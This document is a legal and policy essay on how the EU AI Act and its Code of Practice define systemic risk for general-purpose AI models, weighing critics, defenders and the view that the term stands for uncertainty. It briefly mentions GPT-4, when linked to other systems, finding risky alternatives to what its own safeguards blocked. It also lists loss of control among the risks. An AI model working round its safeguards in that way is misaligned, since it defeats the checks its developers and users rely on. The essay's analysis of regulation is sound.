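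This reading can have odd results. Suppose an older model has a 4% chance per year of causing €1 billion of harm, and the newest model has a 4.2% chance. Because the two chances are nearly equal, the risk is not specific to the newest model and does not count as systemic. Now suppose a different harm of the same size has a 0.1% chance per year with the older model and a 0.5% chance with the newest. This risk could count as systemic, although its average cost with the newest model is €5 million a year, compared with €42 million for the first.

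Such a rule makes sense for misuse because an attacker can choose among models, so restricting the newest one achieves little if an older one gives the same help. The reasoning does not apply to dependence. If most hospitals rely on one model, its failure harms patients even if other models are equally likely to fail.

Hacker and colleagues also see a "moving target problem". As newer models appear, an older one may no longer be among the most advanced, even though just as many people depend on it. The threshold of 10^25 operations limits the problem in practice, since a model that has passed it stays above it unless the Commission raises the threshold. But the provider of an ageing model could still argue that the model's capabilities no longer match those of the most advanced models.

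### Hallucinations as a test case

Hacker and colleagues test the definition on hallucinations, the false or misleading statements that language models produce. They cite a 2024 study by Chelli and others, which found hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4 when the models supplied references for research reviews. Both models are now out of date, but other studies that Hacker and colleagues cite also found that newer and larger models tend to hallucinate less. Judging by rates alone, hallucination is therefore not specific to the most advanced models.

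The risk could still count as systemic if people believed the newer model's errors more readily. Hacker and colleagues point out that an advanced model may write more convincingly and cite sources that look right. Suppose people act on half of the older model's false answers, so that 20% of all its answers mislead someone. With an error rate of 29%, the newer model would do as much harm per answer only if people acted on 69% of its false answers. The risk would have to be significantly higher still to count as systemic. That is possible, but it depends on how people use the answers, and Hacker and colleagues call it a "narrow road" at best.

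Other rules fill part of the gap. A company that uses a language model for one of the Act's high-risk purposes must manage the risk of false output, but most chatbots have no such purpose. The Digital Services Act applies when a very large platform or search engine builds in a language model that, for instance, spreads false information about how to vote.

Under Hacker and colleagues' own framework, hallucinations generally count as a systemic risk. An isolated error does not, whether it is minor, like a wrong birthday, or serious, like ChatGPT's false statement connecting a Norwegian man with the murder of children. The risk becomes systemic when false statements are so common that they damage a society's shared knowledge. The scale is then large, and the harm is collective because people lose trust in sources of information, including evidence in court. False statements also influence decisions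 and pass into other products. Restoring lost trust is harder than correcting individual errors.

### Support from complexity theory and finance

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, use the mathematics of complex systems to reach a similar conclusion. They write that the Act's approach "largely ignores the unpredictable and cascading nature of risks". This claim is too strong, and when they quote Article 3(65), they leave out the clause about propagation across the value chain.

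The examples from Kolt and colleagues make a better case than the quotation. Algorithms that predict house prices can influence what buyers pay, and those prices become data for the next predictions. AI models can learn from text that earlier models wrote, so errors may build up from one generation to the next. In both cases the effect feeds back to its source, whereas a value chain runs in one direction. Kolt and colleagues also expect AI systems with more connections to other systems to be more likely to pass on their failures. That is plausible for many systems, but the simulations of the Polish power grid show that it is not always true.

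Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, add a case in which an AI system's performance depended on its surroundings. The AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business in its offices, and the business lost money. An improved version, with a second AI agent acting as chief executive, did much better. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same improved system lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The losses were trivial, but tests in Anthropic's offices alone would have given a misleading picture of how the system behaved elsewhere. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that rules built around separate models or systems are likely to miss risks that arise in real settings.

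Hacker and colleagues cite two earlier papers as suggesting that the Act's ideas of risk are "predominantly micro or meso-level", meaning roughly that they concern single firms or sectors rather than the stability of the whole system. The description fits Keller, Martins Pereira and Lucas Pires (2024), in *The European Union's Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, who examined the Commission's 2021 proposal and found that its "high risk" category concerned harm to individuals. In finance, the category covered only possible discrimination by software that assesses borrowers.

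A regulator could therefore check whether one bank's software treated an applicant unfairly, without asking whether many banks used similar software and were about to make the same bad loans. Keller and colleagues compare this to the situation before the 2008 crisis, when international banking standards relied heavily on the judgements of credit rating agencies, whose models failed to assess risks accurately. The proposal did consider how many people a system could harm, but Keller and colleagues argue that harm to many people differs from a loss that spreads from one firm to the next. They also suggest that uniform rules could make AI products more alike, which would itself create systemic risk.

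Their analysis stops in February 2023, before the Act had a category for general-purpose models with systemic risk, so it supports a criticism of the older high-risk rules but cannot show that the later definition has the same fault. They also concede that the Act may have been the wrong way to protect financial stability, which other EU laws and authorities already partly cover.

In the other paper, Kutterer mainly objects that the definitions are circular. The Act defines systemic risk in terms of high-impact capabilities, and those in terms of the most advanced models, so a reader learns little about what makes a risk systemic. Kutterer notes that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4 lists about a dozen risks, most of which had already appeared in smaller models. She asks whether the law would leave out a risk already known from smaller models even after it had become systemic.

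One new risk in GPT-4 was that, when linked to other systems, it could find risky alternatives to what its own safeguards blocked. This weakens any sharp contrast between capabilities and interactions. A more capable model may be able to do more with its connections, so some risks could be both specific to advanced models and dependent on interaction.

### Does the framework depend on interaction or on scale?

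Hacker and colleagues apply their framework to discrimination, hallucinations and environmental damage, and all three pass. The test would be more informative if one had failed. The examples that do fail, single discriminatory outputs and isolated false statements, are too small or too rare. Hacker and colleagues give no example of a very widespread harm that fails because its parts do not interact, and they do not say how many of the four dimensions a risk must have. In practice, scale seems to decide most cases.

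Hacker and colleagues' view of the Digital Services Act also suggests that the AI Act's restriction to advanced models troubles them at least as much as the absence of interactions. They think the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does, partly because it isn't restricted to the "most advanced" platforms. Yet it selects platforms by their number of users, a threshold that an authority could apply without knowing anything about connections. It does require those platforms to consider how recommendation algorithms amplify content, which is a kind of interaction.

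They are also inconsistent about what "specific" covers. They conclude that large-scale discrimination does qualify under the Act, although the evidence on whether newer models are more biased is mixed. One of their reasons is that companies use the most advanced models more widely, so bias in them does more harm. By the same reasoning, the Act would also cover hallucinations, which they say are hard to fit under it. The reasoning also fits the Act's wording poorly, because the number of users is not one of a model's capabilities.

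They can make a better argument about discrimination, without comparing old and new models. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. If they make their mistakes independently, about one good applicant in 3,000 is rejected by all five. If they all use the same model, and it judges each person the same way every time, one in five is. The number of wrong rejections is the same, but with the shared model they all fall on the same people, who may be unable to find work at all. An auditor who examined each employer separately would find a 20% error rate in both cases.

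The employers in this example depend on the same supplier, as in Hacker and colleagues' first level, but they do not strictly interact, because no mistake spreads from one to another. The view is therefore easier to defend as the claim that the Act neglects how parts are connected, including what they share. This claim covers both cascades and shared dependence, but still excludes harm that is merely common, such as deaths in separate car accidents.

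### Regulating a source without mistaking it for the system

A defender of the Act can reply that regulating individual companies can be part of a systemic approach, because lawmakers can regulate one source of a risk without assuming that it is the whole system. International nuclear agreements, for example, make a plant's operator liable for an accident even when a supplier contributed to it. Bank regulators impose stricter rules on individual banks whose failure would threaten the rest. Mehta proposes the same for AI companies, along with monitoring of risks that build up across several companies.

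Hacker and colleagues accept much of this. They propose that the Act separate the question of what makes a risk systemic from the question of which models should carry the duties in Article 55. Legislators could still limit the duties by computing power, measured capability, release date or the size of the provider. Such limits could spare small firms, make the law easier to apply and direct enforcement to the most likely sources of systemic risk. But legislators would present these limits as policy choices, without implying that other models cannot cause systemic harm. Hacker and colleagues would also drop the requirement of an impact on the EU market, and they want more attention to fundamental rights.

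The separation would matter in practice because the definition determines which risks the covered providers have to assess. Without the word "specific", the maker of an advanced model would clearly have to consider hallucinations even if older models produced more of them. However, if legislators kept computing power as the main test, the hospital model would remain outside the duties, and some dangerous specialised models might too. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) finds that ESM3, a biology model that could make it easier to develop biological weapons, seems to fall into a gap in the current rules. That gap is real, but it concerns what ESM3 can do and is not evidence about neglected connections.

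Financial regulators also have to decide which sources to regulate, and they look at a firm's place in the system. Keller and colleagues list three criteria that international financial bodies use: the firm's size, whether others could replace its services, and its links with the rest of the system. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes similar criteria as "capability-neutral" and concludes that an AI model on which many firms rely would meet them. The hospital model would probably meet them too, but the very capable model with a few hundred users would not.

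Capability is a useful criterion because a company can test for it before release. Dependence appears only later, when hospitals have already adopted the model and may find it hard to replace. Mehta's proposed risk score for models that AI companies use internally accounts for both. It multiplies a model's computing power by its autonomy and its reach, so a capable model with no connections would score close to zero. He sets a minimum value for the reach of very capable models because a company can quickly connect one to other systems. Legislators concerned about both could test for capability before release and for dependence afterwards. The drafters' October 2023 idea of counting the high-risk applications built on each model could have served as the test for dependence.

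## The view that the Act and its Code of Practice kept enough to be usable

The AI Act dropped the idea of counting the applications that depend on each model, but it kept several passages about how harm spreads. A defender of the law could start from these passages and argue that the Act and its Code of Practice preserve the core of the risk-governance concept as duties that a company can carry out and an authority can check.

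Nobody seems to have published this defence in full. Parts of it have supporters, but the people responsible for the Code mostly defend it on other grounds. The independent experts who led the drafting of its safety and security chapter call the chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world" in a statement published with the full text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They add that the "core component" of the Act's definition of systemic risk is that a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. The European Commission (2025) describes systemic risks as "risks from the most advanced models". CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. This assessment supports the claim that the chapter is usable, but it has no bearing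 on whether the law kept anything from the OECD or Renn, a question on which the legal texts are better evidence than their supporters' statements.

### Recital 110 and the value chain

Recital 110 is the part of the Act closest to the risk-governance concept. In the European Commission's online edition, its examples of systemic risk begin with major accidents and "disruptions of critical sectors", which is close to the OECD's idea of damage to the systems that society depends on. Later examples include interference with critical infrastructure and a chain reaction that could affect a whole city. Under the recital, systemic risks increase with a model's reach as well as its capabilities, and also depend on its access to tools and how the provider releases it. Read alone, recital 110 would give an official good reason to worry about a model that runs appointments in most of a country's hospitals.

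But a recital only helps courts interpret a law and cannot override an article. Under Article 3(65), the chain reaction matters only if the risk is also specific to high-impact capabilities.

The article has its own clause on spreading, but its grammar leaves unclear whether it is the risk, its impact on the market or its negative effects that can spread "at scale across the value chain". The Code applies the clause to the impact and makes this one of three *essential characteristics* of a systemic risk. The others are that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities and that it has a significant impact on the EU market. Under this wording, a harm that cannot spread is not systemic, however large it is. The OECD's definition did not require that a harm be able to spread.

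The condition probably does not exclude much in practice. The Code requires every signatory to treat help with chemical weapons as a systemic risk. If an attacker gets that help directly from a provider's own chatbot, the harm may be terrible, but it does not pass along a chain of firms. A defender could reply that the dangerous ability passes into every product built on the model, so the attacker could have used any of them. Help with chemical weapons would then meet the condition, but so would almost any fault in a popular model.

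### Six contributing characteristics

The Code's Appendix 1 also lists six *contributing characteristics*, which are the best evidence for this view. The table pairs each with the nearest property in Renn's list.

| Characteristic in the Code | Nearest property in Renn's list | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Compounding or cascading | Effects that cross boundaries | Well, if the chain reaction leaves the sector where it began |
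| Asymmetric impact | Nonlinear cause and effect | Fairly well, since a few actors or events can do disproportionate harm |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | Tipping points | Partly, since much ordinary damage is also permanent |
| High velocity | Tipping points | Weakly, since a system can tip suddenly but many fast harms involve no tipping |
| Risk increases with reach | Effects that cross boundaries | Weakly, since a model can have many users in a single sector |
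| Risk increases with capability | None | No match |

The first three matches are close enough to be useful. A provider that applied them would ask whether one failure could set off others, whether a small event could do great damage, and whether anyone could undo that damage. Speed corresponds better to UNDRR's concern with how quickly the parts of a system affect one another.

Even the good matches are inexact. Renn's idea of nonlinearity covers slow pressure that builds up unnoticed, like fertiliser in a lake. The Code's asymmetric impact concerns the number of actors or events behind a harm, and a single terrorist with a bomb would satisfy it. The Code's wording seems to suit deliberate attacks better than gradual change.

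Three of Renn's properties have no direct counterpart among the six: tangled causes, the role of chance and the lack of public attention. Other parts of the Code make up for some of this. Its list of possible sources of risk includes interactions with other AI models, and its opening principles state that precaution is important where scientific data do not allow a complete assessment.

### From the first draft to the final text

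The European Commission published the first draft of the Code in November 2024 and the second, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, in December. The table compares how the two drafts and the final text treat the types, nature and sources of systemic risk.

| | First draft | Second draft | Final text (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that signatories must always treat as systemic | Six | Five | Four |
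| Large-scale discrimination | One of the six | One of the five | An example to draw on when looking for further risks |
| Cascades | One possible "course of events" | A consideration for identifying systemic risks | A contributing characteristic |
| Feedback loops | Included | Absent | Absent |
| Risks that stay hidden | Included | Absent | Absent |
| Difficulty of reversal | Absent | Included | Included |
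| Reliance on a small number of models | Absent | An additional risk to consider | Absent |

The drafters moved towards the risk-governance concept in one respect, their treatment of cascades. In the first draft, a cascade was only one way a risk might develop, alongside a "linear" course of events. From the second draft onwards, cascading became a reason to regard a risk as systemic. The second draft also described cascades that "may permeate multiple layers of systems or of society", which is closer to Renn than the final wording about triggering "other systemic risks or chain reactions".

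The most important loss, shown in the last row, is the second draft's requirement that signatories consider the "single points of failures" that arise when a whole system relies on only a few models. This is almost exactly the shared dependence in the example of ten services and one supplier. The final text still mentions risks to critical sectors and lists the number of business users and end users as a possible source of risk. A careful provider could infer the same concern from these two provisions, but the Code no longer states it.

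In the first draft of the Code, the drafters named six systemic risks and then, in a box of open questions, asked readers which criteria should determine whether a risk is systemic. In the second draft, they presented a set of considerations and explained that these had, in effect, "been used" to select the five risks on the list. Because versions of all five risks were already in the first draft, the considerations may have helped to confirm the list but can hardly have produced it.

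The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules, raised a different concern in a note in the second draft. It pointed out that systemic risk is a basic concept of the Act and must mean the same for every provider, including those that do not sign the Code. It therefore suggested that the list might belong in official guidelines.

### What the characteristics decide

The four risks on the final list are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Whether loss of control belongs there is a separate dispute. Signatories must identify all four in every case, so a provider has to assess them regardless of the contributing characteristics.

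For any other risk, the provider follows three steps:

1. It compiles a list of risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole that could stem from the model.
2. It analyses the characteristics and sources of each.
3. It decides on this basis which of them are systemic.

The contributing characteristics matter in the second step, but the Code does not specify how many of them a risk must have or how much each counts. A provider whose most advanced model ran appointments in most hospitals could accept that an outage would have four of the six: it would be fast, spread to other services, grow with the number of users, and could start from a single fault. The provider could still conclude that the risk is not systemic, because an older model in the same position would cause the same disruption. The risk would then lack the first essential characteristic,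 being specific to high-impact capabilities.

The removal of discrimination is a further sign that the characteristics do little to determine which risks are listed. Discrimination was on the fixed list in the second draft but was dropped from the third, in March 2025, and is absent from the final list, although the final text keeps the second draft's characteristics of speed, cascading, irreversibility and asymmetry. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the digital-rights group CDT objected that recital 110 explicitly mentions both discrimination and privacy. The chairs' emphasis on advanced capabilities may explain the change, since the second draft had traced discrimination to a model's tendencies, but the chairs give no reason for it in their statement.

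Critics also doubt that the basic terms are clear enough to apply. The legal researcher Theodoros Karathanasis finds that "high-impact" and "significant impact" invite confusion about where a risk comes from and how far it extends, according to a summary of his paper on the Chair AI Regulation's page *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*. In the paper's title, he asks whether providers will exploit the ambiguity. Providers have some room to do so outside the four specified risks, where they make the first judgement themselves.

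The steps a provider must take after identifying a risk are probably a better argument for the Code than the list of characteristics, because they also apply to the four specified risks. The provider must write scenarios of how the risk could materialise, model the pathways leading to it, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The IRGC also recommends scenarios, and the OECD admired the way nuclear engineers trace chains of events, though no supporter of the Code appears to have made this comparison. The Code also allows a qualitative estimate, such as "moderate", where numbers would suggest more precision than anyone has.

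The provider must still define risk levels for each of the four specified risks in terms of the model's capabilities, though it may add other measures. It can use other criteria instead only for risks outside those four, and only if capability levels are unsuitable. A provider could presumably set a limit based on how many hospitals have no alternative to its model, but it would first have to decide that their dependence is a systemic risk.

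### Acting at the source

One practical argument for the law does not depend on its wording: a flaw in a widely used model can enter everything built on it, so it makes sense to deal with the flaw in the model. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on AI and society, made this argument in response to the Code's third draft. She compared general-purpose models to car engines. In her view, regulators set safety standards for an engine instead of separately certifying every vehicle model that uses it, and the Code does the same for the models at the core of thousands of applications.

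Critics of the Act accept the mechanism behind this argument. Hacker and colleagues describe a single model, widely adopted across critical infrastructure, as a "monoculture" whose failure could disrupt hundreds of applications at once. Marcus's comparison with cars is less exact than she suggests, because EU law sets standards for engines but also requires approval of whole vehicle types. If anything, this helps her case, since the AI Act also combines duties on models with rules for some of the products built on them.

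The benefit of acting at the source depends on how well the provider does it. Suppose a thousand firms build products on a model with a dangerous flaw. If each firm tests its own product and has a 95% chance of finding the flaw, about 50 products will reach the public with it. If only the provider tests, with the same 95% chance, the average is still 50, but there is a 95% chance that no product has the flaw and a 5% chance that all thousand do. Testing only at the source saves much work but replaces many small failures with a rare large one, as in the OECD's supertanker example.

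Providers are probably more likely than their customers to find serious flaws, because they know how they trained the model and can examine its inner workings. They can also correct a model once for everyone who reaches it through their servers. If customers test too, and their chances of finding the flaw are independent of the provider's and of one another's, the average number of flawed products falls from 50 to 2.5. The argument therefore gives strong support for including providers, but much less for including only them.

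Acting at the source also leaves users dependent on the model and its provider. Fixing a flaw in the model does not help a hospital that relies on it if the provider's data centre burns down or the company goes bankrupt. One of the Code's remedies could even cause an outage, because a provider that finds a model's risks unacceptable may have to restrict, withdraw or recall it. That is the right response to a model that helps people make weapons, but everyone who relied on it for ordinary work would lose it at the same time. The measure that sets out these options does not cover what those users should do in the meantime.

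### A duty needs someone to carry it

The other practical argument is that the Act makes someone responsible. The IRGC observed that nobody has a recognised right to act on a whole system, and UNDRR's Philippine example showed how a shared problem can end up as nobody's job. Article 55 places the duty on the provider, so if the provider of a covered model has not assessed the risk of cyberattacks, the AI Office knows which company to contact. No official or scholar appears to have defended Article 55 as an answer to the IRGC, but it roughly meets the OECD's 2003 request that the law state who must do what.

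The small number of companies also helps make the rules usable. The chairs wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, few enough for the AI Office to deal with each one individually. They warned that the computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, and asked the Commission to raise it or otherwise limit the duties to the most advanced ones. The final text also requires each provider to describe how it allocates responsibility for systemic risk internally.

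Choosing who has the duty can also influence which risks the law covers. The second draft listed, as one consideration for selecting a systemic risk, whether it was "assessable at the level of model providers". The drafters admitted that a provider can sometimes assess a risk without being able to reduce it. This test is sensible for a code that tells providers what to do. But while a provider can find out fairly directly whether its model helps people write malicious software, it is much harder for it to learn whether a trick that defeats its safeguards also defeats those of its competitors, or how many of its customers have a second supplier. A law that includes only risks a single company can assess will therefore tend to leave out risks that depend on several companies.

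The final Appendix 1 no longer contains this test. The four risks specified in the appendix would mostly pass it, although manipulation is harder to assess than the others because its effects depend so much on the audience.

### An early attempt to classify the risks

Eight days after the first draft of the Code, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) published a broader list of systemic risks in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They adopted the Act's definition, which they took to mean large-scale threats to whole societies or economies, and reviewed how academics describe such risks. They acknowledged that "systemic risk" means something different in finance.

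Uuk and colleagues searched three databases for English-language work that mentioned AI together with phrases such as "systemic risk", "existential harm" or "societal impact". They found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 after duplicates were removed. Three researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts, checked 112 documents more closely and kept 86. From these, the team drew 13 categories of risk, including loss of control, damage to democracy, environmental harm and concentration of power. They also listed 50 sources of risk.

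Six of the 50 sources clearly concern interconnection. Three involve shared dependence: the dominance of a few models, common platforms that become central points of failure, and reliance on a provider that customers cannot easily replace. The other three are cascades through AI networks, harmful interactions between AI components, and heavy reliance on AI in critical sectors such as finance and health care. A seventh, combinations of regulatory, management and operational failures, is borderline. Most of the rest concern model capabilities, competition among companies and governments, or weaknesses in oversight.

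Each source has one entry in the list, regardless of how many papers discuss it or how much harm it could do, so interconnection's one-eighth share of the list does not measure its share of the problem. Uuk and colleagues state that they did not judge whether any of the risks was plausible. Their search terms also favoured work about the size of a harm. The search would have missed a paper on cascading failures in AI systems if the paper never used "systemic risk" or one of the other chosen phrases. Because they began with the Act's definition, their results cannot show whether that definition is good.

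They also acknowledge that many of the documents had not been peer reviewed and that the classification came from a rapid first reading, which they intended to refine. They found that systemic risks from AI usually build up gradually, more like climate change than a sudden event, whereas the Code treats speed as a sign that a risk is systemic. The two are compatible because speed is only a contributing characteristic, but a provider that used it to filter risks could miss much of what the taxonomy covers.

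Later work has focused on how to address and measure the risks. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 possible measures. The experts considered a broad range of them effective and technically feasible, and reporting safety incidents and sharing security information were among those that stood out. The survey records expert opinion and does not test whether the measures work. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, argues that evaluating systemic risk must go "beyond traditional capability assessments". It proposes combining capability tests with safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for harmful behaviour. Together these would give a fuller picture of a model, but they would not measure how many hospitals or other institutions depend on it.

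Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh say more about interconnection in their 2026 paper. Kasirzadeh had also worked on the 2024 taxonomy, which listed the dominance of a few models as one of 50 entries. In the 2026 paper, she and her co-authors made that dominance the first of four levels of systemic risk and rejected the definition the taxonomy had adopted.

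## The view that the legal term stands for uncertainty

Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, argues that legislators used the AI Act's term "systemic risk" as a proxy for their uncertainty about what general-purpose AI models would do to society. On this reading, they had a rough idea of which models to worry about but could not say what would go wrong. Carey doubts that the term describes a kind of risk, whereas the Act's critics and defenders mostly assume that it does and disagree about how well.

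The drafting history gives him some support, since the Spanish presidency conceded in a note of October 2023 that knowledge of these risks was still evolving. The Act's general definition of risk also depends on the probability of a harm. If nobody can estimate that probability, it is hard to see how there is a risk in the Act's sense.

Hacker and colleagues find a similar suggestion in Keller's and Kutterer's papers that the label has more to do with "precaution under uncertainty" than with an identified threat to a system. Only Kutterer's paper can support this, because Keller and colleagues ended their analysis before the label existed.

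### Risk and danger

In *Risk*, the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann contrasted risk with danger, rather than with safety as people usually do. He called a possible harm a risk if people trace it to a decision, and a danger if they trace it to something outside the decision-maker's control. Iguchi, in *Risk Sociology and the Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*, lists God, demons, nature and other people among the outside causes.

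The same event can be a risk for one person and a danger for another. A hospital that buys appointment software takes the risk that the software will fail, but for a patient who had no say in the purchase, the failure is a danger. Iguchi applies the distinction to the dispute over who or what caused the Fukushima disaster. Someone who blames the tsunami treats the disaster as a danger, while someone who blames decisions about the plant treats it as a risk. Better measurements of the wave would not necessarily settle the dispute, because the two disagree about whom to hold responsible.

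Carey uses the distinction briefly to make two complaints. The first is that a model will look safe if its provider meets the Act's duties, even though the provider has only made decisions about an uncertain future. The second is that the term makes the law appear to have dealt with these risks, while leaving open whether they exist and how far they extend.

Luhmann's distinction also helps explain the Act's use of the word "risk". Calling the unknown effects of AI a risk attributes them to the decisions of providers, and the Act can then impose duties on those providers. For most other people, who don't decide how a model is built or released, the same effects remain dangers.

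### From an unknown system to later rules

Carey starts from finance, where he says systemic risk arises inside a system of institutions, instruments and markets, and one failure causes others because the parts depend on each other. Some harms from AI could also arise inside a technical system, such as air traffic control, but many would come from how models interact with society, for instance if they weaken democratic processes or reinforce inequality. The 2008 financial crisis is well documented, whereas in 2025 Carey called the systemic risks of general-purpose models "speculative, diffuse".

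This contrast is too sharp. Hacker and colleagues point out that research on finance has long allowed for shocks from outside the financial system as well as inside it. Even when a system is familiar, its risks may be poorly described. Castellano, in *Don't Call It a Failure*, argues that financial regulation is poorly equipped to deal with the basic dynamics of systemic risk because it takes a reductionist view of them. Still, the EU's financial definition at least specifies the system that has to survive, while the AI Act refers to "society as a whole", which rules out very little.

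Carey next argues that the law cannot describe harms that science has not yet described. His example is EU fishing rules, which set the mesh size of nets so that small fish could escape and maintain the stock. Experts later questioned the policy of catching the larger fish, because it removed the ones most likely to have large offspring. The legislators who wrote those rules had a scientific theory to rely on, even if it turned out to be doubtful, while those who wrote the rules for general-purpose models had much less.

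They dealt with this by measuring each model against the most advanced ones, a standard that Carey calls recursive. A provider can learn from it how its model ranks, but not what harm the model might do. If next year's best model can do twice as much, the standard rises with it, even if nobody has learned anything about the harm either model could cause. Carey similarly objects that the threshold of 10^25 operations, which about 25 models had passed when he wrote, is precise but doesn't identify the risks the law is meant to prevent.

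The law therefore leaves others to describe systemic risk. The Commission can change the threshold and the criteria through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers the legislators gave it. The Code of Practice supplies a list of risks, and providers identify and assess the risks of their own models. Carey expects providers to favour risks they can measure with technical tests. He cites as evidence the Code's third draft, which moved risks to fundamental rights from the compulsory list to a list of further risks to consider.

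He was writing about that draft. The final Code requires every signatory to assess four specified risks, so the term has more content in practice than he found in it. But that content came from a later, voluntary document, which is roughly what one would expect from his argument.

### Kusche on harms that nobody can rank

Carey follows the sociologist Kusche and others in finding the Act's use of risk partly arbitrary. Kusche also starts from Luhmann but emphasizes values more than missing knowledge.

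With older technologies such as nuclear power, regulators tried to separate the experts' job of estimating how likely an accident was from the politicians' job of deciding whether the benefits justified the risk. The separation was never complete, but it made sense because people could agree on what a reactor accident was without first agreeing on whether to accept the risk.

Kusche argues that this separation fails when the things at risk are fundamental rights and public values. Suppose a chatbot refuses to answer any question about an election. It will spread less false information about candidates, but also less true information. Whether the chatbot has reduced a risk or created one depends on how much each effect matters, which can't be determined by counting the refusals. According to Kusche, the Act's risk categories look like the results of an assessment but rest on political choices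 between values.

Kusche argues that adding systemic risk made this worse by extending the Act to almost any kind of harm. Most of the examples in the Act's recital could be restated as harm to fundamental rights. The term seems to add scale, since harm to a society may be more than the sum of separate violations. Kusche sees no obvious connection with the older research on systemic risk, and expected the value judgements to be left to the people writing the codes of practice.

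Kusche's argument differs from Carey's, although Carey draws on it. If the problem were only ignorance, research could eventually solve it. But if Kusche is right, people who knew exactly what a model would do could still disagree about whether it posed a systemic risk. Kusche also leaves the term a little meaning of its own, namely scale.

### Why the disciplines may never agree

Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario (2025) give another reason to doubt that research will settle the matter. Their article is mainly about the Digital Services Act, with an appendix on the AI Act. Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, cites it for the point that no unified theory explains systemic risk for society as an interconnected system. Ecologists, doctors and economists each have their own theories, but none was made to explain how an AI model's output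 could damage something like democracy. Loi and his co-authors call this lack of a theory an "epistemic gap".

They also describe a *convergence problem*. As Hacker and colleagues summarise it, researchers in different disciplines can legitimately model systemic risks in incompatible ways, and neither regulators nor companies have a principled way to get them to agree on one account.

Suppose an AI model produces twice as many false news stories before an election as its predecessor did. A computer scientist who counts the stories reports that the risk has doubled. A social scientist who surveys voters finds that hardly anyone has changed their mind, and reports that the risk is the same. A lawyer may think both have overlooked the main problem, which is that some of the stories violate the rights of the people they describe. All three could be right about what they studied. To combine their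 findings, an official would have to decide how much weight to give each one, and none of the three experts can make that decision for the others.

AlgorithmWatch's *Researching Systemic Risks under the DSA* (2024) describes a small trial. The organisation, which studies the effects of algorithms on society, collected more than 30 real cases from online platforms and picked out seven as "grey areas". It asked outside experts to argue for and against treating cases as evidence of a systemic risk, and they did not always agree. The organisation had picked the seven because they were hard to classify, so this is only weak evidence of a convergence problem.

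Marsh and Loi, in *A Dual Track Approach to Systemic Risks*, suggest accepting some of this disagreement. They would let companies and researchers use different methods but standardise parts of the process, so that regulators can treat everyone alike and compare results across services. That seems sensible, but a regulator would still have to decide which of two conflicting accounts to believe.

A term can still have meaning without a theory behind it. Doctors could recognise an epidemic long before they knew about germs. They disagreed about the causes of epidemics, and sometimes about where one ended and another began, but people who heard the word understood that many of their neighbours were falling ill.

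### Whether the term has any content of its own

EU judges have already interpreted "systemic risk" in the Digital Services Act, which does not define the term. Amazon challenged the Commission's decision to designate its store as a very large platform under the Act. It argued, by analogy with banks, that a marketplace can pose systemic risks only if it belongs to a system of interconnected institutions through which trouble can spread.

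On 19 November 2025, the EU's General Court rejected Amazon's analogy between systemic risk in finance and systemic risk under the Digital Services Act. It held that the risks covered by the Act are systemic because they "could affect a significant part of the population of the European Union", and that a company outside any interconnected system can cause them. Palumbo's *What makes a risk “systemic”?* concludes that connections now matter under the Act only if they add to a risk's scale and impact. A contributor to the blog EU Law Analysis (2026) agrees that the court moved away from a narrow model of contagion, but thinks it rejected only Amazon's particular use of the analogy.

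The ruling weakens the claim that the term is only a placeholder. "A significant part of the population" is vague, but it plainly excludes a fault that affects forty people. The ruling does not settle what the term means in the AI Act, because that law has its own definition, with conditions about capabilities and spread.

Another, simpler objection to Carey is that if the term stood for uncertainty, it should apply less as people learn more. If tests proved that one of the most advanced models reliably helps people make nerve agents, uncertainty about the model would fall, but the case for calling this a systemic risk would become stronger. A small model with an unfamiliar design, on the other hand, could fall outside the category even if nobody who studies it understands it.

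Carey himself relies on a fuller meaning. Like Hacker and colleagues, he objects that the computing threshold can miss a systemic risk from a smaller model built into critical infrastructure. He could not make this objection if "systemic risk" meant only that nobody knows what a model will do.

His view fits the threshold better than the definition. The threshold is used in place of knowledge about a model, and a provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing what its model is like. Uncertainty probably explains why legislators chose such a broad term and such a crude test for applying it, but the term could still mean something more definite than uncertainty.

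### The reply from risk governance

Someone who works on risk governance could accept most of this and still see a link with the older concept. Uncertainty and ambiguity are two of the three difficulties in the IRGC's framework, and Carey, citing Renn, lists both among the main characteristics of systemic risk. Kusche's conflicts between values and the disagreements between disciplines closely resemble ambiguity. A legal term that stands for uncertainty would still keep part of the older concept, even if its drafters never read Renn.

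Some researchers go further and say that part of the uncertainty is permanent. *Measuring, modeling, and managing systemic risk* traces it to human free will. People who are unsure what others will do may also suspend their usual rules and habits, and a model based on the old rules cannot predict the new ones. On this view, no legislator could have written a complete list of harms, so the Act's vagueness is less of a flaw.

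But uncertainty alone does not make a risk systemic. The side effects of a new drug are uncertain too. Renn attributes the uncertainty of systemic risks to the structure of the system, so an analyst who accepts his explanation knows to study that structure, even without any probabilities.

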